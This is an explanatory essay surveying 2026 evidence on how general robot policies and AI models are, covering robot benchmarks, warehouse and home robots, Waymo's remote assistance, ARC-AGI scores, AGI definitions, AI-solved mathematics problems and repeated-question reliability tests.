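University researchers have built tests to identify which changes cause failures. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence, on three table-top jobs: lifting a block, standing a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. They recorded demonstrations in only two diagonally opposite quarters of the table, then tested the model with objects placed across the whole table, using three table heights and three camera positions. This took 2,331 trials on a real robot, at about a minute each. Robotics papers usually report fewer than 15 trials per task.

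Performance was most sensitive to the position of the object, slightly less to the camera and least to the height of the table. This ranking partly reflects how far the researchers moved each one. The unfamiliar quarters were about 15 cm from the familiar ones, the new camera position was about 75 cm from the old ones, and the new table height differed by only 2.5 cm. Changing the camera and the table height together reduced performance by about as much as the two separate losses combined. This matters more for robots in homes than the ranking does, because a stranger's kitchen changes everything at once.

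Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, report results from LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks that a robot cannot pass by repeating its training. One version swaps the positions of objects but keeps the instruction the same, and the other keeps the scene but names a different object in the instruction. The models π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA perform well on instructions they have seen, but π0 and OpenVLA scored 0% on both versions. π0.5 scored between 8% and 38% when the objects moved, depending on the group of tasks, and 0% or 1% when the instruction named a different object.

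Xu and colleagues favour the explanation that the training data is imbalanced. A ten-second recording with 50 actions a second contains 500 time steps of images and movements, but usually only one written instruction. A model can predict most of the movements from the images alone, so training does little to make it use the words, and it ends up inferring the task from the images.

Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival training method, so they had an interest in low scores for the established models. But their own best version averaged only 27%, so the test was hard for their method too. Physical Intelligence's results support this finding, since the older models also did badly when the company asked them to put the dishes in the bin. Xu and colleagues did not test π0.7, which handled those reversed instructions much better.

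The decline was smaller on a milder simulated test. π0.5 had to pick up the right object and put it in the right container, with the layout, the camera and the wording of the instruction changing each time. It succeeded 84% of the time with familiar objects, 70% with new objects, and 50% with new objects in a new environment.

The lowest scores on ordinary household work come from *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), a set of 365 simulated kitchen tasks. Researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and the chip company NVIDIA trained four models on 100 human demonstrations of each of 300 tasks. They then tested the models on single skills, such as opening a drawer, and on longer tasks that require several skills in sequence. Half of the longer tasks were not in the training data.

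| Success rate (%) | Diffusion Policy | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 15.7 | 36.3 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| Longer tasks from training | 0.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| New longer tasks | 1.25 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

GR00T N1.5 is NVIDIA's own model, though Nasiriany and colleagues do not claim that it is the best method in general. The models were tested in kitchens from their training data, and each had trained on tens of thousands of simulated demonstrations, so the scores are not just the result of unfamiliar surroundings.

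Much of the fall between the first row and the second occurs because a longer task requires several skills to succeed. If π0.5 succeeds at each skill 40% of the time and the skills are independent, it should complete 16% of two-step tasks and about 6% of three-step tasks, which is roughly in line with its 7.1% on longer tasks from training. The new tasks were of similar difficulty, so the further fall to 1.2% comes from their novelty.

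These figures are very different from the 60% to 80% that Physical Intelligence reports for unseen tasks, but they also measure something different. In RoboCasa365 the robot had to complete several steps without help. The unseen tasks that π0.7 completed were mostly either short or coached, and π0.7 is a newer model.

Zero-shot success can also understate what a model has learned. Nasiriany and colleagues later trained GR00T N1.5 on 50 demonstrations of each new longer task. It succeeded 11.2% of the time without earlier training on other kitchen tasks, 23.8% with earlier training on 50 of them, and 32.3% with 300. Training on other tasks helped with the new ones, though it was far from enough by itself. Adding 1,615 hours of computer-generated demonstrations lowered the success rate to 22.7%, apparently because their quality varied. This fits the finding that variety in π0.7's data mattered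 more than quantity.

Learning new tasks also damaged old skills. A model trained on the single skills succeeded at them 41.5% of the time. After further training on tasks of two or three stages, its success rate on those skills fell to 13.9%, and after two more rounds of training on longer tasks it was 10.6%. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can avoid it by mixing the old data into the new training, and a household robot that learned jobs one after another would need this or a similar remedy.

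### Who ran the tests

The highest success rates come from the companies that build the models, which also chose the tasks, ran the trials and scored them. Ai and colleagues published detailed scoring rules, which helps, but a company could still choose tasks on which its model does fairly well. An average over tasks that Physical Intelligence chose is therefore a poor estimate of how often π0.7 would succeed at a job that a householder chose. To estimate that, somebody would have to draw jobs at random from a long list of what people want done, and try them in many homes. The test of instructions in new places covered six rooms, compared with the hundred homes in Ellefsen's coffee test.

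The scoring rules can also require less than a task's name suggests. A robot gets full marks for the air fryer task if it opens the drawer, picks up the sweet potato, puts it in and closes the drawer. It does not have to set the temperature or notice when the food is burning. None of the trials measured how a robot performs over a whole day of such work, or how often it breaks something.

Universities would be the natural places to check companies' results, but Brooks points out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that they cannot afford to compete. Language models learned from text already online, whereas robot companies pay people to perform thousands of hours of manual tasks and record them. Academics mostly work with models that companies have released. The tests by Liao, Xu and Nasiriany used π0 or π0.5, which are at least two versions behind π0.7. Since the worst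 results come from outsiders testing older models and the best from companies testing their own newer ones, we can't tell from these experiments how much of the difference is due to progress.

Videos are even weaker evidence. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot company Figure, includes a continuous four-minute video of a humanoid emptying a dishwasher, putting the dishes away, then loading and starting the machine without human help. This shows that the robot has done it once, but as Newman warns, a demonstration video may record the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever is hard for the robot.

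### What counts as unseen

Another problem with the company results is that nobody can say for certain what a model's training data contained. Ai and colleagues searched at length for the source of π0.7's knowledge of air fryers. They found two recordings of a robot closing one in somebody's home, and some further examples in a public dataset from a different kind of robot arm. *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review report, published in October 2026, mentions this data as a possible explanation for the sweet potato result.

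Ai and colleagues concede that, in general, parts of a supposedly new task may well be in their dataset because it is so large. Those parts could appear under another label or in the background of another job. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that a user who wants a potato cooked will not mind where the pieces came from.

This is a good answer for the user but a less good one for a forecaster, because a robot that recombines pieces will get stuck wherever a piece is missing, and the air fryer result does not show how often that would happen. Still, pushing a drawer shut, as in the two recordings, is very different from opening it, fetching a potato and putting it in, so if the robot was recombining pieces, they were small.

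The objection is also weaker against some experiments. A company knows which of its robots it has used to fold laundry, so the shirt result does not depend on searching millions of scenes. The reversed table-clearing result does not depend on such a search either, because the training data favoured the wrong answer. In simulated tests, researchers can keep whole tasks out of the data they supply, but they cannot rule out similar tasks in the data a company first used to train the model.

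### Touch

Brooks raises a more fundamental doubt in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that skilled handling needs data about touch, which a robot cannot get from watching people. For example, a video of someone fastening a button does not show how hard their fingers press.

π0.7 is a partial counterexample. It has no sense of touch, and it can still fold shirts, peel vegetables and make espresso. Evidently a robot can do a fair amount of delicate work by eye. The jobs on which it succeeds may, of course, be the ones where sight is enough.

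Figure's newer robot has touch sensors and a camera in each palm, and the company says these let it take out individual pills, push precise volumes from a syringe and pick small objects out of clutter. This supports Brooks on the importance of touch but casts doubt on the prediction in his essay's title, since a present-day humanoid has the sensors and apparently uses them. However, Figure has not separated the effect of touch from that of the palm cameras, which let the robot see what its own hand would otherwise hide. The training data that companies collect also includes some information about touch, since Brooks says that some of the gloves people wear to record demonstrations measure force.

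### Whether more data will be enough

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said at Davos in January 2026 that no company building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to *Media Monitor*. He thinks the methods that worked for language do not work for robots. Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics says the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed, and he expects useful home robots to take another ten years.

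Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. The comparison explains why reading does not teach a machine to make a bed, but it is a weaker objection to models that learn from physical experience. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 waking hours by the age of four, while Generalist AI already had 270,000 hours of recordings for GEN-0 in 2025. Robots are still not ahead of four-year-olds, so the number of hours cannot be all that matters.

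That can support either side. It may mean, as LeCun and Hurst believe, that the method of learning is wrong, since a child learns so much more from each hour. A child also chooses what to try next and feels the result, while GEN-0 learned from recordings of what others did. On the other hand, companies have not yet found a limit to the method. Generalist AI trained GEN-1.5 for over eight months, and its error in predicting movements on data held back from training was still falling. This doesn't show that the robot is useful, but it suggests that the method can still improve.

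If variety matters most, the practical obstacle is the cost of recording enough different tasks in enough different places. Companies hope that video of ordinary people will be a cheaper source of training data. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to film people doing everyday activities. Trained on human video alone, Figure's robot learned to navigate cluttered rooms from instructions in everyday language. Navigation doesn't require handling objects, however, so this result doesn't show whether video can also teach a robot to use its hands.

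## What robots do in factories, warehouses and homes

Few commercial robots work like π0.7. Factories had about five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. The total doesn't show how many of these robots learn and how many follow a program. Epoch AI gives no count either, but its review of autonomous robots excludes scripted and remotely operated robots, which are the majority.

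The sceptic's first step is therefore a fair description of the robots now in factories, but the stock changes slowly. Even if every robot installed in 2025 had learned its job, those robots would make up only about an eighth of the total.

### Epoch AI's 14 tasks

For its February 2026 review, Epoch AI chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. It judged the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, on reliability, speed, cost and how well it handled new places and objects. It then placed each task in one of five categories.

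| Category | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying people around large buildings; delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the abilities shown, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
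| Significant limits in the lab | Separate skills shown, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Only fragments shown | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Epoch AI picked the 14 tasks partly because there were enough demonstrations or deployments to judge, so the list leaves out jobs that hardly anyone has tried to automate. Two tasks out of 14 therefore does not mean that robots can do a seventh of physical work.

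The robots in production do narrow jobs. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items in and out of storage compartments at close to human speed and adjusts its grip to avoid crushing a bag of sweets. It works in an area without people and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Stretch, from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right container first. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

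Robots that mainly move around are more advanced than robots that handle things. According to Epoch AI, this is because a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably.

A Dyna Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention, and the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Epoch AI still rated laundry as validated only in the lab, because a household robot would also have to fold jeans, sheets and sweaters.

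Robots fall further short on the tasks lower in the table. No robot had done every part of cleaning a kitchen. The robot that came closest to assembling furniture positioned the planks of a simple shelf while a person drove in every screw. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad.

Epoch AI does not consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot 2.5 times slower than a person could match a person's eight-hour shift, but most robots are three to ten times slower. In an uncut one-hour video, Figure's package-sorting robot was about four times slower than a worker, so it would do about five hours of human work in a 20-hour day. Speed matters less in a home, because the robot can work while the owner is out.

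Later results from 2026 strengthen some of these ratings without clearly changing them. π0.7 folded a shirt with arms that the company had never used for laundry, adding to the existing evidence of transfer in that task. Kim and colleagues automated a South Korean production line, showing that learned controllers can fit flexible cables in a real factory, though not that they can do so inside a cramped PC case. In cooking, Epoch AI noted that no robot had learned new recipes from a few demonstrations. GEN-1.5 can learn short tasks, such as opening a jar, from a single demonstration, but these are much simpler than cooking a carbonara.

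### Robotaxis and the people who help them

The largest change since February has been on the roads. Waymo, an American company that carries passengers in driverless cars, had 3,000 vehicles in February and 4,000 by October. It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the state regulator's data that Waymo completed about 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

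A task-specific robot can still adapt to a wide range of situations. A robotaxi, for example, only drives, but it has to cope with streets full of people whose movements aren't known in advance. A welding robot, by contrast, works on parts that a fixture holds in place.

Waymo's robotaxis also handle some situations badly. The company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that, as the service spreads to 15 American cities and beyond, the cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for.

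Remote staff help Waymo's cars, but the company says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these staff do not drive. The car sends them a question when a situation is unclear, and can accept or reject the answer. About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February, or one for every 43 vehicles.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies in early 2026 how often their self-driving cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). The California data now give a partial answer for Waymo. In the third quarter, its remote staff helped at 161,824 stops, about four for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. At that rate, the four million miles that Waymo drove each week in February would have included about 20,000 such stops, fewer than two an hour for each agent on duty. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months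 and places. Waymo has also raised with the regulator the question of whether the cars needed this help to proceed.

These figures suggest that the cars do nearly all the driving themselves, but they still sometimes need help from remote workers. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. One agent for every 43 cars can also be too few when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests that responses were delayed and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to iTiger's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*.

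Other companies are well behind Waymo. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. A California official said in March that Tesla was not running an autonomous service in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Zoox gave its first paid rides in Las Vegas in August.

### Humanoids in homes

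Home humanoids depend much more on people. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO would not be fully autonomous at first and that human operators would control it, which raises questions about privacy. By October it was on sale, and an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

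While an operator is steering NEO, each robot needs one person, who works from another building, so no labour is saved. If the operator earned $15 an hour, a month's subscription would pay for about 33 hours of steering. The business can grow only if the robot learns to do most chores alone.

When an operator can do a chore by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body and hands must be good enough for that chore, and it lacks a policy, the software that would choose its actions without the operator. Vargas (2026) makes a similar point about NEO in *Home robots can already walk*. The robot's hands are impressive, with touch sensors and controllable force, but everyday chores still require reliable autonomy.

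Carmakers and logistics companies are also testing humanoids, according to n-tv's *Humanoide Roboter* (2026). The Chinese battery maker CATL already uses them for a specialized task, plugging connectors into battery packs. It claims 99% reliability at human speed, which Epoch AI considers notable because the connectors hang from flexible cables.

### Why 95% is not enough

Errors compound over the steps of a chore, as they do over a series of instructions. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing *n* steps is

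$$P = p^{\,n}$$

Suppose emptying a dishwasher takes 20 steps. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time would finish the job 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish 98% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every error ends the chore, but a robot that drops a spoon can often pick it up again. Let *r* be the probability that the robot notices a failed step and is able to try it once more. Its chance of getting past that step is then

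$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r\,p$$

| Success at each attempt | No recovery | Second try after half of failures | Second try after every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If a robot succeeds at 95% of its attempts, learning to recover from every error would help nearly as much as raising its success rate at each attempt to 99.9%. Some evidence suggests that robots can recover. Figure's package-sorting robot occasionally struggled during its hour of work but never got stuck for long, and another company's robot corrected earphones that it had put into their case crookedly. But some errors, such as smashing a glass, can't be undone. Recovery is particularly hard in cooking, as Epoch AI points out, because the food keeps cooking while the robot corrects its mistake.

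The steps are not really independent either. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half of all homes and at 90.1% in the other half, where the lighting is poor or the cupboards are unusual. Its average is still 95%, but it would complete 98% of 20-step chores in the easy homes and 12% in the difficult ones. The overall completion rate of 55% would be higher than the simple formula predicts, but customers in the difficult homes would still find the robot too unreliable.

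Factories and laundries avoid much of this problem because they can break work into short, separate jobs, whereas one failure in a household chore can waste all the steps before it. At a 99.4% success rate, Dyna's robot would have spoiled about five of its 850 napkins, and each failure would have affected only one napkin.

### What videos and sales can tell us

A company can film a success long before its robot is reliable. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the creator of a set of difficult household challenges, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, without sensing force. According to Epoch AI, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded at these challenges about 52% of the time on average. A robot with that success rate has a 97% chance of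 succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a company can easily film a success in an afternoon. The videos were still informative, because they showed an expert that robots didn't need force sensors for something he had thought required them.

Newman warns that cuts and changes of speed can also make a robot look faster and more reliable than it is, and says one very impressive video has a suspicious number of camera cuts. Viewers often can't tell whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, included a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, one had partial labels, and five had no statement. The tenth had no captions to check.

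An uncut hour of video of a robot working is better evidence than a minute of highlights, and a comparison run by outsiders is better still. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends RoboArena, a community-run service that tests robot policies and ranks them by a chess-style rating. The ratings only compare policies with each other, so even the best one could be too unreliable to sell.

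If a robot isn't on sale, that is only weak evidence that nobody can build it, partly because it may be too expensive to sell widely. Epoch AI estimates that a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would find a large market at around $20,000. A household that pays $175 for a weekly cleaner would recover that price in a little over two years. Figure's humanoid costs $130,000, which the same household would need about 14 years to recover, so even a capable robot could have few buyers at that price.

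Safety rules and liability can also keep a capable machine off the market. Zoox has federal permission to deploy up to 2,500 of its vehicles a year, but California has not yet authorised it to charge for rides, so its rides in San Francisco are free. Whether Zoox can charge depends on the state, even though the car is the same. A home robot's maker would have to consider who pays when the robot scalds a child. A failure rate that is acceptable for folding towels would be far too high for carrying boiling water.

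The market gives some evidence of what robots can do. Many people want their laundry done, and investors have put billions into robotics, so if a cheap and reliable laundry robot were possible today, somebody would probably be selling it. Physical Intelligence still had no revenue in October, when it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Its rival Skild AI said in September that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. Sales can also overstate ability, since people can already buy a NEO that somebody else has to operate.

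### Specialists and generalists

Roboticists disagree about whether general-purpose robots are the right goal. At a debate in autumn 2026 at IROS, one of the largest robotics conferences, Mason argued for specialists by comparing robots to animals. He said that evolution has produced many species suited to different niches, and that nobody thinks turning an ant into a human would improve it. He also said that robots in early science fiction were all humanoids, and that engineers made progress when they realised robots could take other forms.

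In the conversation published by AIhub, Joydeep Biswas argued that a robot on wheels mainly has to plan positions to pick up a block and put it elsewhere, whereas a humanoid also has to deal with forces, velocities and accelerations to stay upright. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested in the same conversation that a group of different robots working together might match a person's range of abilities.

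The usual argument for humanoids is that buildings and tools are designed for the human body, so a human-shaped robot could use them without changes. Biswas accepts this reasoning but says that it assumes a humanoid that works, and that nobody has one today. Another argument for general-purpose robots is that a small workshop, unlike a car factory, cannot spread the cost of a custom welding line over many thousands of cars. Households also don't have room for a separate robot for each chore.

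Much of this disagreement is about robots' bodies, and a general model does not need a humanoid one. Physical Intelligence's partners run its models on their own machines, including a wheel loader that fills a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence argues that construction, surgery and warehouse work each take a whole company to automate, and that the task would be insurmountable if each company had to solve the problem of physical intelligence from scratch. Some experimental evidence supports sharing a model. The Toyota Research Institute compared a fine-tuned general model with models trained for single tasks in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. The general model did at least as well on nearly all the tasks.

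The service that Physical Intelligence opened to outside developers on October 13, 2026 also shows that these models are still far from general in practice. Developers generally need to upload their own recordings and fine-tune the model first, because it can't yet do a new job reliably from a written instruction alone.

The amount of data varies widely. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of the household challenges, and succeeded about half the time. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, with 70% success, and 3,000 for a messier version, with 40%. Most developers therefore turn a general model into a specialist. This fits the sceptic's description of today's robots, but producing the next specialist from a few days of recordings is very different from programming it from scratch.

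## Tests of how general AI systems without bodies are

Most software is at least as task-specific as a welding robot. A chess program, for example, can only play chess. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are different because a user can give the same model a contract, a computer program and a photograph without retraining it. They also aren't limited by robot hardware such as grippers. If machines in general fail outside a fixed set of tasks, tests of these models should show it.

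Researchers measure generality mainly by how efficiently a system learns something new or by how many human abilities it already has.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He thus treats it as a general ability to learn rather than a collection of task-specific skills. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently, unless that person had already played something similar for years. Chollet's measure therefore accounts for both practice and prior knowledge.

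His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people find easy and that a system cannot solve from memory. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both how the game works and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, scores each completed level by

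$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

Scores rose very quickly in 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gives results for OpenAI's model in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results announced on December 4.

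| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 competition, 2025 | Best entry | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 competition, 2026 | Best entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 competition, 2026 | Best entry | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra got its two scores under different set-ups. In the standard one, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other, which produced the higher score, preserved its internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with them,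 although the test then measures the model together with its memory software.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of game levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and made up a shorthand to keep track of them. A system that could do only what it had practised would have failed, although practice on similar puzzles may have helped GPT-6 Astra.

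The main objection is that the tests cover only one kind of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of AGI, warns that the tests may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and just as efficiently, so a perfect score on one set of games would fall well short of that definition.

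The tests also capture only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game but ignores the huge amount of data the model was trained on. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that computing costs could differ by a factor of more than a thousand between systems with similar accuracy.

### A score based on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take the other approach. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities into groups and underlies nearly all major IQ tests. (The theory classifies abilities without explaining how the mind produces them.)

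The test has ten parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each part is worth up to 10% of the total score, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 is now several versions old, so its score describes AI in 2025.

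Critics mainly object to adding up the points from the ten parts. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, observes that a system that cannot store long-term memories loses only 10 points. Many models of the time lacked this ability and relied on long inputs or outside databases to make up for it. A person who could not remember anything from yesterday would have trouble holding almost any job, however well they did on the other nine parts.

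*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that penalises such gaps. It uses a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the *s* values are the ten ability scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest abilities. For example, a system with 100% on nine abilities and 1% on the tenth would get 90% when *p* is 1, 63% as *p* approaches 0, and 9% when *p* is −1. The proposed measure combines the results over a range of *p*. On this basis GPT-5's score falls from 57% to about 24%, although nothing about the model has changed.

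Both versions also rely on an assumption from IQ testing, that a good score on a short reasoning test goes with good reasoning elsewhere. This is usually true of people, but it may not be true of a machine that learned in a completely different way, so the machine's results on actual work matter more.

### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence of breadth comes from mathematics. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. In August, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten problems, each open for at least a decade, according to a Forbes article quoted by Slashdot. The problems came from fields as different as group theory, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography, and every solution had a proof that a computer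 could check.

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. For 42% of the 372, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the other proofs and repaired 14.

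OpenAI's math results each took about three hours of ordinary computing time on average. Almost all came from one AI agent that received one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The same model worked across most areas of mathematics without anyone building a specialist model for each one.

One of the October results makes it very hard to believe that the model found the answers in its training data. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter are points on a plane, and mathematicians have long known that they all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, at 1/2.

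Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that narrows towards nothing. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8. Together, these two regions make up a quarter of the strip. It follows that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the prediction is off by at most about 10⁷⁰.

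The model could not have retrieved this proof, because mathematicians had not proved even a weaker version, with 0.999 in place of 7/8. The proof runs to 199 pages, and a computer has checked it in Lean. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the theorem an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full hypothesis. Proving it took more than OpenAI's standard procedure, and presumably far more than three hours of computing.

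The proof still builds on known methods. It introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering numbers, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two of the other problems, which he said "could not be farther apart". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions deeply creative and remarks that mathematicians also tend to reuse a few tricks. As with π0.7 and the air fryer, the model may be recombining familiar pieces, but here it combined them in ways that specialists had missed for decades.

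On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of the AI results (a fifth) than of the human results of the past decade (a quarter). This is evidence against some people's suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes do by searching through many cases.

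Mathematics suits AI unusually well because its problems have exact statements and a proof is either valid or not, advantages that most jobs lack. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The same models make mistakes on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

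The researchers, who work at Google, grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They kept an original only if at least three of four people got it right. Each model answered every question six times without tools. From these answers the researchers calculated the model's average score on a single try and its chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The second measure requires 16 correct answers in a row, so a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would achieve this for only 85% of families.

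| | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Among the 12 best models, when a family of four questions caused any trouble, the trouble was usually with only one of them, so the mistakes did not usually mean that a model lacked an ability altogether.

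The researchers did not ask people the variants or test them repeatedly, so the results don't show that people are more reliable than these models. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' scores on a single try. If people got each question right 90.8% of the time and their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row about 21% of the time.

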